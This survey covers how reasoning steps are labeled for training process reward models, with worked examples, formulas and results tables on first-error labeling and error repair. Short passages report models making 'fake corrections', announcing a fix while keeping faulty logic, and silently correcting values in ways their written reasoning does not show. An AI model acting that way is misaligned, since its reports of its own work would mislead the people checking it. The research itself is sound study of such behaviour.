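# Recoverable and fatal errors in the labeling of reasoning steps

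## Step labels and the rule of stopping at the first error

Large language models usually work through a mathematical problem in writing before they give an answer. The written work for one problem is called a trace. A step is one unit of the trace, typically a line or a paragraph, and a step label marks it as correct, wrong, or sometimes something in between. People, programs and other language models can all write step labels. A process reward model (PRM) learns from these labels to score each step of new solutions, whereas an outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right.

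Some mistakes in a trace lead to a wrong answer, while others don't affect it because the model corrects them soon after or never uses them. The early projects that collected step labels did not try to distinguish these cases, and their labelers stopped at the first mistake they found.

### Two solutions to one problem

Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The right answer is 98. The model writes the following.

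1. The multiples of 3 sum to 63.
2. The multiples of 5 sum to 45.
3. The answer is 63 + 45 = 108.
4. A recheck of the multiples of 5 gives 50, so the answer is 113.

Step 2 contains an addition error, since 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 is 50. Step 3 counts 15 twice, because 15 is divisible by both 3 and 5 and so appears in both sums. Step 4 corrects the addition error but not the double count.

Solution A goes on to a fifth step, which notes that 15 appears in both sums and gives 98. Solution B stops at 113.

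### What the labels are for

The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among finished solutions. In this procedure, known as best-of-N, a model writes N solutions to a problem and the user keeps the one the PRM scores highest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scores a solution by the probability that every step in it is correct, computed as the product of the step scores. On 234 recent American exam and contest questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, the paper's PRM picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

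A PRM can also guide a solution while the model is still writing it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had a model propose 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one the PRM scored highest, and repeated this until the model gave an answer or reached 15 steps. They then trained the model on the solutions this search produced, so the step labels also influenced the model itself.

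Step scores are also useful in reinforcement learning. Some popular training methods reward each attempt at a problem relative to the other attempts at it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt fails, a reward based on the final answer is the same for all of them and the model learns nothing. Step scores can still distinguish an attempt that went wrong at the end from one that was hopeless from the second line.

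### Labeling up to the first error

Uesato and colleagues had annotators read grade-school word problems, each with a reference solution and the model's solution, and mark the first step with a "major mistake". A step had one if it stated something incorrect, or if one could not reach the correct solution from it "without undoing that step". Every step before the marked one received the label "correct", and the marked step and every later step received the label "incorrect". The training set had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels, a little over six steps per solution. The definition is slightly odd in hindsight because it mentions undoing a step, yet the labels could not show that a model had gone back and undone one.

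Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, built the much larger dataset PRM800K: about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. Labelers knew the right final answer but had no reference solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one route. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral. According to the labeling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check; a positive step is all of that and also makes progress; anything else is negative. (The paper's main text describes "neutral" more loosely, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid.)

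In a first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, people judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all of them were bad. For the rest of the dataset, they read whole solutions that the model had already written, and the task ended at the first negative step, leaving later steps unlabeled. Another version of this first-error rule, used in the DeepMind work of Uesato and colleagues, marks all later steps wrong.

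Lightman and colleagues gave practical reasons for the rule. They wanted a fair comparison between process labels and outcome labels, and labeling steps past the first mistake would have given the process side even more information. They also wanted to limit labeling costs. Without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to look for its first mistake anyway, so labeling steps up to that point takes about as much work as judging the whole solution.

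Neither reason implies that later steps are unimportant, but the rule did little harm for most of the solutions it was applied to. In a short solution that goes straight from the premises to the answer, a mistake carries into the steps that build on it and no later step corrects it, so a labeler who stops at the first error doesn't miss a correction. Solutions like Solution A, which makes an error and still reaches 98, would also have been rare, because the team deliberately showed labelers wrong-answer solutions that its current PRM had rated highly. In the second phase, only 13.2% of solutions ended in a correct answer.

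There is also a conceptual reason to stop at the first error. Labelers then don't have to decide whether later steps that build on the error are correct, which can be argued either way. In an example from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a step finds x = 2 where x should be 3, and the next steps may do flawless algebra on the wrong number.

Their benchmark tests whether a model can apply the rule. Given a problem and a solution, the model must identify the earliest wrong step, or answer −1 if there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of two accuracies, where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the model identifies the earliest wrong step and b is the share of error-free solutions for which it answers −1.

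F1, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracies on faultless and faulty solutions, is low if either accuracy is low. One small mathematics model accepted all of the faultless grade-school solutions but located the error in only 15.5% of the faulty ones, so its F1 was 26.8.

Among the benchmark's solutions with correct final answers, expert annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest set, which draws on Olympiad-level mathematics. The solutions were short, averaging between five and nine steps.

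Where the first error falls depends on what the labeler counts as an error. In ProcessBench, a missing justification is an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), which derives its step labels from the proof-checking language Lean, marks the first step that lacks justification, even if the step is true. Its verifier should therefore tend to flag steps earlier than the ProcessBench annotators did, and the number of such early flags rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three successive checkpoints of one training run. The paper attributes most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference in convention, but it does not test this directly, and a verifier that flagged too many steps would produce the same pattern.

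### Errors that no later step can undo

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give the rule a formal version. Write q for the problem and s₁, …, s_T for the steps. The prefix τ_{:t} is the problem together with the first t steps. A step is erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Since later steps inherit the error, the authors regard the correctness of those steps, taken singly, as ill-defined, and they attach labels to prefixes instead. The label y(τ_{:t}) is 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 if it contains none. (Here 1 is the bad value, the reverse of the usual habit.) It follows that

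y(τ_{:t+1}) ≥ y(τ_{:t}).

Once a prefix is labeled 1, every longer prefix is also labeled 1. The label of the whole trace is the largest of its prefix labels, so one wrong step makes the whole trace wrong.

The inequality always holds if y records whether the text so far contains a mistake, because later steps don't erase it. It becomes a substantive assumption if y is a judgment of whether the reasoning *now stands*, and for that reading Jia and colleagues restrict their main analysis to reasoning without self-correction. In an appendix, they sketch an extension that drops retracted conclusions and judges only the derivation still in force, so y can return to 0 after a repair. They present the extension as conceptual and report no experiment on it.

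The restriction affects training because their method learns only from final answers and treats any trace with a right answer as free of error. For Solution A, the formula gives y = 1 but the final answer gives 0. They treat such conflicts as label noise and measured its effect by replacing some of the correct training traces with faulty ones still labeled "correct". With 20% replaced, average F1 on ProcessBench fell from 64.31 to 61.95. That is a small loss for a model meant to find first errors, but the experiment doesn't test whether finding first errors is the right goal.

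A similar assumption underlies Conditional Reward Modeling, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They define z as the first step at which a trace enters a "wrong state", meaning that it can no longer yield the correct answer. Let h(t) be the probability that this happens at step t, given that it has not happened before. The probability that the trace is still on course after step t is then

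S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Every factor is at most 1, so S(t) never rises. A trace that enters a wrong state cannot leave it. Unlike an error under the first-error rule, a wrong state depends on the final answer, so a trace that ends correctly never entered one, even if it contains slips. Solution A therefore has no wrong state, while Solution B must have entered one during its four steps.

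But those four steps are word for word the same in both solutions. Training on Solution A pushes h down at each of them, while training on Solution B pushes their combined probability of failure up, so the model's estimates must fall somewhere in between. That is reasonable for an estimate of the chance of success, but it does not show whether step 2 is wrong.

Gan and colleagues drop the assumption. In their model a prefix is either valid, with no unresolved error, or invalid, and each step carries two probabilities: α_t, that it breaks a valid prefix, and β_t, that it repairs an invalid one. If p_t is the probability that the prefix is valid after step t, then

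p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − α_t) + (1 − p_{t−1})β_t.

If β_t is zero at every step, this reduces to a product of the same form as S(t), and errors become permanent again. A positive β_t allows an invalid prefix to become valid. Their definition labels the successive prefixes of Solution A valid, invalid, invalid, invalid, valid. Step 4 repairs the addition slip, but the prefix remains invalid because of the double count, so a two-state model cannot record the repair.

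The step labels in the training data come from PRM800K, where labeling stops at the first error, so they include no example of a prefix that contains an error and then corrects it. The model can learn about correcting errors only from traces in which only the final result is labeled.

### The two solutions under the first-error rule

The table gives the labels for the running example. Solutions A and B share the first four rows, and only Solution A has the fifth.

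| Step | Labeling stops at the first error | Later steps count as wrong | Prefix label y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiples of 3 sum to 63 | positive | correct | 0 |
| 2. Multiples of 5 sum to 45 | negative | incorrect | 1 |
| 3. 63 + 45 = 108 | none | incorrect | 1 |
| 4. Recheck gives 50, so 113 | none | incorrect | 1 |
| 5. 15 is in both sums, so 98 | none | incorrect | 1 |

In both solutions, the decisive label is at step 2, for a slip that is corrected at step 4. The double count at step 3 accounts for the whole difference between 98 and 113, but no label distinguishes it. Step 3 is either unlabeled or labeled "incorrect", like the step that fixes the slip and the step that reaches the right answer. On ProcessBench, the expected response would be step 2 for both solutions, and a model that flagged the double count instead of the slip would score nothing on either.

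The loss can also affect which solution is chosen. Suppose a PRM has learned the middle column of labels well and gives 0.95 to each correct step and 0.05 to each incorrect one. Multiplying the scores gives Solution B about 0.00012 and Solution A about 0.000006. Solution A has the right answer but scores about twenty times lower, because the step that recovers from its error counts as another incorrect step. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step score instead of the product, which would leave the two solutions tied at 0.05. Labels like those in PRM800K give a PRM no guidance after step 2, so its scores for later steps depend on how it generalizes.

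None of this makes the label at step 2 false. The multiples of 5 do not sum to 45, and anyone who wants to know where the trace first went wrong has the answer. What the label leaves out is what became of the error, a gap that *Beyond the First Error* (2025) tries to close with labels for the steps that follow. One could ask four different things about an error like this:

- Did a later step of the same trace correct it, as step 4 corrects the addition slip?
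- If the model started afresh from the point just after the error, how often would it still reach 98?
- Would a small edit, such as writing 50 for 45, remove the error and leave the rest of the argument standing?
- In a trace that failed, as Solution B did, would correcting this error alone have produced the right answer?

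## Errors that a later step repairs

An error is repaired if a later step of the same trace either corrects it or replaces the approach it belonged to. The model repairs both errors in Solution A but only the addition slip in Solution B.

Whether an error is repaired in this sense depends only on the trace it occurs in, not on how likely the repair was or whether another model would have managed it. Judging this requires the complete trace. A labeler who has read only the four steps that the two solutions share can't know whether a later step will correct the double count.

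Repairs became a practical concern with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write much longer traces and use part of them to recheck results or try other methods. *Beyond the First Error*, by a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two Chinese companies, analyzed traces that averaged 6.9 steps on grade-school problems and 25.8 steps on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems. Words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" appeared an average of 12 times per AIME trace.

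Existing PRMs handled such traces unevenly. The group collected two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. Solutions in the first set contained no errors, while those in the second contained errors that the model had later corrected. Three PRMs judged whether each solution was correct. Accuracy fell from 98% on the first set to 88% on the second for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from 93% to 59% for Skywork, and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd. However, a PRM that penalizes a faulty step in the middle of a solution is doing what first-error labels trained it to do.

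### Error propagation and error cessation

To address this, the group kept labeling steps after the first error, using two rules. Under *error propagation*, a step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying something new. Under *error cessation*, a step counts as right if it corrects the earlier mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

They wrote both rules into the prompt of an LLM judge, o1. The judge received the problem, the right answer and the solution divided into steps, and gave each step a short explanation and a score of 1 or 0. Any step that contained a mistake scored 0, so the two rules applied only to steps that had no mistake of their own but followed an error. A third rule applied only to the last step, which scored 1 if its answer matched the right one and 0 otherwise.

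In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed, given their distances and times. Step 5 divides Briana's time by her distance instead of her distance by her time, and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Step 6 ranks the runners and puts Carla second, and step 7 confirms the ranking. Step 8 recalculates all five speeds, repeats the inverted division, and marks the calculations as correct. Step 9 corrects the mistake and moves Briana into second place, and the last two steps confirm this and give the answer. Under the rules, the judge scored steps 5 to 8 as wrong and all the others as right.

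Steps 7 and 8 are useful test cases because both open with "Wait" and recheck earlier work but repair nothing. A scheme that rewarded the appearance of reflection would have given them credit. The binary score hides partly correct work in step 6, which calculates the speeds of three other runners more or less correctly but receives a single 0 for those calculations and the bad ranking together.

With this prompt the group labeled 1.7 million samples and trained a PRM with 7 billion parameters. The problems came from the training part of MATH, a collection of competition-style questions, and from AIME papers of 1983 to 2023. Let yᵢ be the label of step i, and let ŷᵢ be the PRM's score for that step, computed from the problem and the steps up to and including i. For a solution of K steps, the standard cross-entropy loss is

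L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log ŷᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ŷᵢ)], with i running from 1 to K.

For a correct step, only the first term remains, and −log ŷᵢ grows as the score falls towards 0. For a wrong step, only the second term remains, and it grows as the score rises towards 1. The formula printed in the paper swaps the label and the prediction and omits the minus sign. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the printed version would require the logarithm of 0 at every step and the surrounding text describes a standard classification loss.

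### What the later labels add

The group tested the new PRM on the steps of 800 solutions. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted steps that are correct) and recall (the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts), which differs from the F1 score in ProcessBench. The new PRM scored 0.828, and the best of the five others, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 0.768.

A PRM that the group trained on PRM800K had a recall of 0.963 and a precision of 0.640. It accepted nearly all the correct steps, including those that came after an error, but it also accepted many wrong ones. One would predict the opposite pattern, high precision and low recall, from labels that stop at the first error. Math-Shepherd showed that pattern, with a precision of 0.863 and a recall of 0.376. The new PRM was more balanced, with a precision of 0.850 and a recall of 0.806.

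This comparison favors the new PRM, however. The test labels, which came from o1 and human annotators, followed the same rules as its training labels, while most of the rival PRMs had learned other conventions. The result therefore shows that a PRM can learn the rules. To find out whether these rules are more useful than the other conventions, one has to look at what the PRM does with solutions.

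In best-of-64 selection, the new PRM picked a correct answer for 81.6% of the 500 problems in MATH500, compared with 77.8% for the strongest rival. On AIME 2024, both picked correct answers for eight of the 30 problems (26.7%).

The group also ran an ablation, removing part of the method to measure its effect. In one version, they cut off every training solution at its first error. In another, they made the same cut, then added solutions until the number of labels matched the full method. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each PRM picked a correct answer.

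| Test set and number of candidates | Cut at first error | Cut, with added solutions | All steps labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 8 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| MATH500, 16 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| MATH500, 32 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| MATH500, 64 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024, 8 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2024, 16 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2024, 32 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| AIME 2024, 64 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

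With the same solutions, labeling every step is consistently better than labeling only up to the first error, though its margin on MATH500 ranges from eleven problems (with 8 candidates) down to one (with 16). Adding solutions to the first-error set removes most of that advantage. On MATH500, first-error labeling then does worse with 8 candidates, better with 16 and 32, and equally well with 64. This suggests that the later labels help there mainly by increasing the number of labels. A developer with plenty of solutions could get the same benefit by labeling more of them up to the first error, but labeling every step gets more out of each solution when solutions are few or the judge reads each trace to the end anyway.

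On AIME 2024, the full method stays ahead of both alternatives. The group attributes this to harder problems calling for more reflection, which should make labels on repairs matter more. This is plausible, and across four test sets the new PRM's lead over the average rival grew with the amount of reflection in the traces, from 0.4 points on grade-school problems to 8.0 on AIME 2024. But the rivals differ from the new PRM in much more than how they treat repairs, and each AIME gap in the ablation is one or two problems.

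In the selection results, some of the benefit of labeling every step could come from learning to recognize right answers instead of repairs. The group ranked candidates by the score of the last step alone, and under the third rule that step's label records whether the final answer is right. Labeling every step provides this label for every training solution, while cutting at the first error removes it from every solution that went wrong earlier, including those that recovered. An experiment that kept the last label and dropped the ones between the first error and the end would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

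However, a PRM trained on these labels needs an alternative to multiplying the step scores. With the same scores as before (0.95 for a right step, 0.05 for a wrong one) and steps 2, 3 and 4 counted as wrong, the product is about 0.00011 for Solution A and 0.00012 for Solution B. The twentyfold penalty on Solution A is gone, but the product is still slightly higher for Solution B, which has the wrong answer, because a right step can never raise the product. The last-step score is 0.95 for Solution A and 0.05 for Solution B.

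### How often models repair their errors

DeltaBench, a dataset that He, Li and colleagues (2025) presented in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, records more about each part of a trace than right or wrong. It has 1,236 traces from early reasoning models, among them DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average about 4,400 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4 grouped their paragraphs into sections, about 16 per trace, each covering one sub-task such as setting up an equation or checking a result. Annotators with master's degrees and doctorates then gave each section four tags:

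- *Strategy shift*: whether the section introduces a new method, and at which step.
- *Usefulness*: whether the reasoning helps to lead to the right answer.
- *Correctness*: whether the section contains an error, with the step where it first occurs, an explanation and a correction.
- *Reflection*: whether the section reconsiders earlier work, where that begins, and whether the reflection is correct.

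He and colleagues report that about 67.8% of the reflections were useless. They count a reflection as effective only if it leads to the right answer, so repairing an error is not enough. Step 4 of Solution B corrects the slip but would count as useless, because the solution still ends at 113. The figure is also higher because the team used automatic checks before annotation to select traces that probably contained errors, and a reflection in a trace that fails is unlikely to count as effective.

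The models in DeltaBench are now old, but later studies of other models also found few successful corrections. *First Try Matters* (2025) extracts every answer a model proposes in a trace and checks whether each new answer differs from the previous one. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Corrections were rare partly because many first answers were already right. The models even reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

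*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the checking models do after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers this way, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the first complete solution in a trace with the alternatives that the model went on to try. It covers five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper reports a 75% to 83% chance that the later solutions fail to rescue a wrong first one, but those percentages come from a table that also includes cases where a right first solution was spoiled. Counting only cases where the first solution was wrong, the later solutions rescued it between 1.1% and 8.2% of the time, depending on the model and the test. In all ten combinations of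 model and test, spoiled solutions outnumbered rescued ones.

These three studies count changes of answer, so they miss any repair that a model makes before it first proposes an answer. If Solution A had included a recheck of the multiples of 5 before the two sums were added, none of these counts would have included the repair. The studies are therefore consistent with the observation that long traces contain many small corrections, but they show that once a model has reached a wrong answer, more reflection in the same trace seldom corrects it. The five models in *FoE* all date from 2025, and stronger systems may behave differently.

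*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) inserted three kinds of error into reasoning traces. It expected models to recover most often from copying errors, because they can check a miscopied number against the problem. Calculation errors should be harder to repair, because the model has to redo the calculation. The paper expected the fewest recoveries when a wrong value had already spread through several steps, because its repetition looks like confirmation. The runners example fits this account, since the figure of 0.625 had appeared in three steps in a row by the time Briana's speed was rechecked in step 8.

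Models may also be worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in that of other models. In DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models.

### Partial, silent and unannounced repairs

The propagation and cessation rules are clear when a trace contains one error and an explicit correction. Step 4 of the running example is harder to label. It corrects the slip, which makes it right under cessation, but then draws a conclusion from a total that still counts 15 twice, which makes it wrong under propagation. The judge's prompt resolves the conflict only indirectly, by giving a 0 to any step with a mistake of its own before either rule applies. Step 4 therefore scores 0 because its total, 113, is wrong.

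If the model had written the same words as two steps, "5 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 50" would score 1 and "so the answer is 113" would score 0. Credit for a partial repair thus depends on where the steps are divided. *Beyond the First Error* uses steps larger than single paragraphs so that each would hold a complete unit of reasoning and the judge would have fewer to label. Larger steps are also more likely to contain both a repair and an error.

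A model can also repair an error without mentioning it. Suppose step 2 gives 45 as the sum of the multiples of 5, but step 3 uses the correct sum, 50, in "63 + 50 − 15 = 98". Under cessation, step 3 is arguably right because the error is gone. But the text doesn't explain where the 50 comes from, so step 3 would be wrong under LeanPRM's convention, which faults any step that lacks justification. Having the correct answer to the problem may make the judge more lenient here than a reader would be.

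*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls these silent corrections "restoration errors". It treats them as a sign that the written reasoning isn't the process that produced the answer, because the model must have obtained the right value in some way the text doesn't show. A search for them found only cases where the problem was probably in the model's training data. Silent corrections may therefore be uncommon in ordinary use, although the search covered models from 2024 and early 2025.

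Third, the model may switch to another approach without mentioning the error. After step 3 it might write: "Another way is to list the numbers: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, 18, 20. They add up to 98." This removes both errors without the model identifying either. Cessation labels the new step right, and the definition at the start of this section counts both errors as repaired. But the trace now contains two incompatible totals, 108 and 98, and only their order indicates which one replaces the other.

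A change of approach does not always repair an error. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that phrases announcing a switch, such as "let me try another way", were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in traces that ended wrong as in traces that ended right. These are raw counts, and failed traces tend to be longer, so the phrases may not cause failure, though the counts do show that an announced switch is weak evidence of recovery. The cessation rule reduces the risk of mistaking a switch for a repair by requiring the new approach to be free of error, but an error-free approach can still make no progress toward a solution. DeltaBench can record that case because it tags strategy shift, correctness and usefulness separately.

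### Repairs that fail or do not last

Sometimes a model announces a correction and then carries on as before. Jiang and colleagues produced this behavior by inserting prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces to tell the model it had made an error early on. They sorted the responses into true corrections, refusals, and *fake corrections*, where the model edits the text but its later reasoning still follows the faulty logic. While the model was still on its first solution, 67.1% of the responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. In later solutions, 64.2% were fake and 31.1% were refusals, leaving about 5% as true corrections.

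In a fake correction, one step announces a correction and the next goes back to the old value. Under a scheme that labels one step at a time, the first step may be flawless on its own and score 1, while the second scores 0. Each label is defensible, but anyone who counted the steps that score 1 after an error would record a repair that had no effect.

A model can also undo a real repair. Lee and colleagues define *answer drift* as a trace ending in a wrong answer after the model had committed to the right one earlier. They cut each trace at its intermediate answers and label each segment by whether the answer at its end is right. This requires only the answer key and a program that finds phrases like "the answer is", so it takes far less work than having a person or an LLM judge read every step.

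The saving means a partial repair can be labeled negative. Solution A gives the answers 108, 113 and 98 in turn. Everything up to 108 is labeled neutral, the segment ending at 113 negative, and the segment ending at 98 positive. Step 4 corrects the slip but is labeled negative because it falls in the segment ending at 113.

In reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues rewarded positive segments, giving less for each repeated confirmation, and penalized negative ones. Traces that drifted from a correct answer also earned partial credit, which shrank as the text after that answer grew longer. The scheme slightly raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average over four mathematics tests, from 56.95% to 57.48% when added to one standard training method and from 58.13% to 59.45% when added to another. With the second method, however, the score on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. With the first,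 removing the partial credit lowered the average by 2.9 points, more than any other change the team tried, which suggests that a model can learn from a failed trace if the labels separate its good part from its bad part.

In *BiVerify*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked corrections over several rounds of revision. A model writes a complete solution, then a checking loop tests the answer against the problem's conditions and goes through the reasoning in order, using software tools for the calculations. When a check fails, the system revises the solution and checks it again, up to four checks in all. They ran the system on 170 competition problems with seven model settings, or 1,190 cases, and 647 of those began with a wrong answer. The answer became right at least once in 288 of the 647 cases, and was still right at the end in 261.

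| Course of the answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then right and right from then on | 248 |
| Wrong at first, then right, then wrong again, right at the end | 13 |
| Wrong at first, right at some point, wrong at the end | 27 |
| Right at first, wrong at some point, right at the end | 16 |

About 91% of the corrections (261 of 288) therefore lasted to the end. That figure doesn't carry over to repairs within a single trace, because Zou and colleagues tracked whole answers, not steps, and an outside loop with its own tools decided when to revise. The loop also has an external stopping rule, which a model reflecting within its own trace lacks. It stops as soon as one version of the solution passes both kinds of check. By the fourth round, 55% of the cases had stopped this way, so many corrections faced no further revision that could have undone them.

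The categories carry over. A repair can last, be lost and regained, or be lost permanently. Anyone who reports a repair rate has to specify whether it counts errors that were ever repaired or only those still repaired at the end. For *BiVerify*, the first rate is 44.5% (288 of 647) and the second is 40.3% (261 of 647). The second better fits the definition used here, because an error that a later step brings back can still ruin the result.

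### The label on the original error

Cessation changes the label of the step that repairs an error, but not the label of the step that made it. In the running example, steps 2 and 3 score 0 in both solutions, although the two errors have different outcomes.

| Error | Label of its step | In Solution A | In Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition slip, step 2 | 0 | repaired at step 4 | repaired at step 4 |
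| Double count, step 3 | 0 | repaired at step 5 | never repaired |

The last two columns can't be reconstructed from the scores. In Solution A, the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The final 1 shows that the trace recovered, but not how many errors there were or which step dealt with each one. Step 4 repaired the slip but has the same score of 0 as the slip itself. The scores would also be the same whether no later step used an error or the model found and fixed it.

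Some of the missing information is in the judge's written explanations. In the runners example, the judge traces the faults in steps 6 and 7 back to step 5. The PRM trains only on the scores, though, so these links are lost. DeltaBench has a similar gap. Its annotators record where an error occurs and whether a later reflection is correct, but none of the four tags connects the reflection to the error it repaired.

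Anyone analyzing finished traces could easily add a "repaired" mark to the original error, but the mark would be harder to use in training a PRM, which scores each step from the prefix alone. Propagation and cessation suit a PRM because both rules depend only on the current step and the ones before it, whereas a "repaired" mark depends on text that the model hasn't written yet. The double count would get opposite marks in Solutions A and B, the same conflict that arises in Conditional Reward Modeling, so a PRM could at most learn from such marks how often errors of that kind are later repaired.

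## Errors that later steps do or do not rely on

Some errors never need to be corrected. Suppose the model in the running example had added after step 1, "There are seven multiples of 3 in this range." There are six, but the error doesn't affect the answer because the sum of 63 is right and no later step uses the number of multiples.

An error is unused if no later step, including the final answer, relies on the wrong content. In the diagram below, an arrow from one step to another means that the second uses something from the first. "Plan" is the decision to add the two sums without subtracting 15.

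```
remark "seven multiples of 3"    (no arrow leaves it)

step 1 ----63--------+------------------+
                     v                  v
step 2 ----45----> step 3 ---plan---> step 4 ---113---> step 5 ---> 98
```

Step 3 relies on the addition error because it adds the incorrect 45. No later step relies on that error, since step 4 recalculates the sum. The double count carries over from step 3 to step 4 and, in Solution A, to step 5 as part of the total of 113. Solution B ends at step 4, so its answer relies on the double count.

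Step 4 also refers to step 2, but only to check its value, so no arrow joins them. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that makes the same distinction when drawing these graphs for long traces, one of which has 97 steps. The tool marks a step as "polluted" if an earlier error has reached it, and uses a separate kind of link where a step expresses doubt about an earlier one.

If the remark were the only mistake in a solution that ended at 98, the version of the first-error rule that marks all later steps wrong would reject correct steps that the error propagation rule would accept.

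A reader can judge which steps rely on earlier ones only from what the text appears to use. A step may repeat an earlier value without needing it, or the model may reach its answer in a way the text doesn't show. Changing a step and observing what the model writes next is a more direct test.

### Changing a step and letting the model continue

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They rewrote one step to make it false, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The method goes back to Lanham and colleagues (2023), who inserted mistaken steps into chains of thought. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) adapts the same edit to test LLM judges.

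In one example, a step about buying 3 apples, for a total of 8, becomes a step about buying 7, for a total of 12. The continuation falls into one of three classes:

- *Bypass*: the model carries on as if the altered step weren't there ("So she has 8 apples total").
- *Correction*: the model points out the mistake and recovers ("Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7").
- *Propagation*: the model follows the altered step to a wrong answer ("She now has 12 apples").

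Two of the seven kinds of alteration changed a number or an arithmetic sign. The other five were verbal, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or denying a true premise. Jia and Mu placed the alterations a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace.

The tests were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The table covers 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B-IT, 7,791 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,603 from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table's figures are percentages, and "accuracy" is the model's score before any alteration.

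| Model | Test | Accuracy | Bypass | Correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma | MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma | BBH | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama | MMLU | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama | BBH | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek | GSM8K | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
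| DeepSeek | MMLU | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek | BBH | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, propagation becomes more common as questions get harder for the model. Jia and Mu attribute this to the model depending on the written steps for hard problems, when it can reach the answer to easy ones without them.

The comparison between tests isn't quite fair, because at first only GSM8K received numerical alterations. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma. Verbal alterations to GSM8K solutions propagated in 6.5% of 5,400 cases. Numerical alterations to multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks, propagated in 64.5% of 939 cases. Within MMLU, where the format and the alterations stayed the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts, though the global facts figure is based on only 54 continuations.

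In a regression over all 28,584 Gemma continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of alteration for 0.8%. Within a single task, however, the kind of alteration can matter a great deal. On multistep arithmetic, numerical alterations propagated in 64.5% of cases and verbal ones in 18.6%. On two other BBH tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, numerical alterations did slightly less damage than verbal ones. This is expected from the dependence graph, since a false statement does harm when it replaces something that later steps depend on, and a changed number is often irrelevant in a logic puzzle.

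An error's position also affects whether it propagates. Alterations a quarter of the way through propagated in 33.5% of cases, and those three quarters of the way through in 22.5%. This is partly because an early error has more steps after it that could use it.

DeepSeek's low propagation rates are harder to interpret. Jia and Mu attribute them to training that taught the model to check its work. But they altered the numbered steps that follow the model's thinking section, so the model may have worked out the answer before it reached the false step.

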